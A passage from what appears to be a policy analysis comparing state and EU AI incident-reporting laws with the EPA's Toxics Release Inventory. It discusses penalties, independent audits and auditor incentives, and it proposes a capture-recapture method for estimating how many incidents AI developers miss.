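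A $1 million penalty is small for the large developers the law covers. Each has yearly revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of that. In theory, a factory that withheld one TRI form for a year could owe over $9 million, because the penalty grew every day. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of worldwide turnover, is much larger for a big company.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, whereas the TRI also let citizens sue. In New York and Illinois a state agency can also act on its own, but only against a large developer that fails to file an accurate registration statement or to pay its share of the law's running costs. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor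 of 2, when one internal indicator implied 1.97, might well be exempt.

### Independent measurement

The TRI had no routine independent measurement, so doubts remain about whether releases of the 17 chemicals really halved. Researchers could partly check the reported figures against air monitors that the companies didn't control. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check what happens inside an AI company, so an AI reporting law would need to require more independent measurement than the TRI did to be as useful.

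Illinois comes closest, requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in AI safety and can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. This access should let auditors repeat METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports at every large developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

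The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The audit provisions don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or require a second team to repeat any of the work. Fixing the pay in advance removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but an auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

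The auditor mainly checks compliance rather than measuring risk. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. A developer that wrote an undemanding framework could follow it fully and receive an excellent audit. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar limitation, and researchers found no detectable effect on emissions.

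Another gap is that the audit tests compliance with the section of the Illinois law on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would probably look at how a developer identifies incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but the law doesn't clearly require anyone to check whether the developer reported them all. Illinois accepts a federal law as a substitute only if it includes independent audits of incident reporting, so the drafters may have thought their own audit covered it.

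The EU code comes closer to measurement in one respect, because it requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the models (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). But it makes exceptions, for example if a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Evaluators are in short supply, so companies could rely on this exception quite often. The code also focuses these tests on the model, whereas many of the recent incidents began with weak controls inside the company.

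Outsiders could check whether a developer's incident count is complete by searching the same records independently and comparing the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer reports 90 incidents for a quarter. An outside team searches the same logs without seeing the developer's list and finds 60 incidents, 45 of which are also on the list. The developer therefore caught 75% of the incidents the team found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 90 ÷ 0.75, or 120, and the developer missed about 30.

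Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and it works only if the two searches are independent. If some incidents are hard for both teams to spot, the true total is higher than the estimate. The outside team also needs complete logs, which it may not get. The investigators at OpenAI found gaps in their first set of transcripts. No current law requires such a check. Adding one to the Illinois audit would provide a regular estimate of how much AI companies had left out, which EPA never had for toxic releases.
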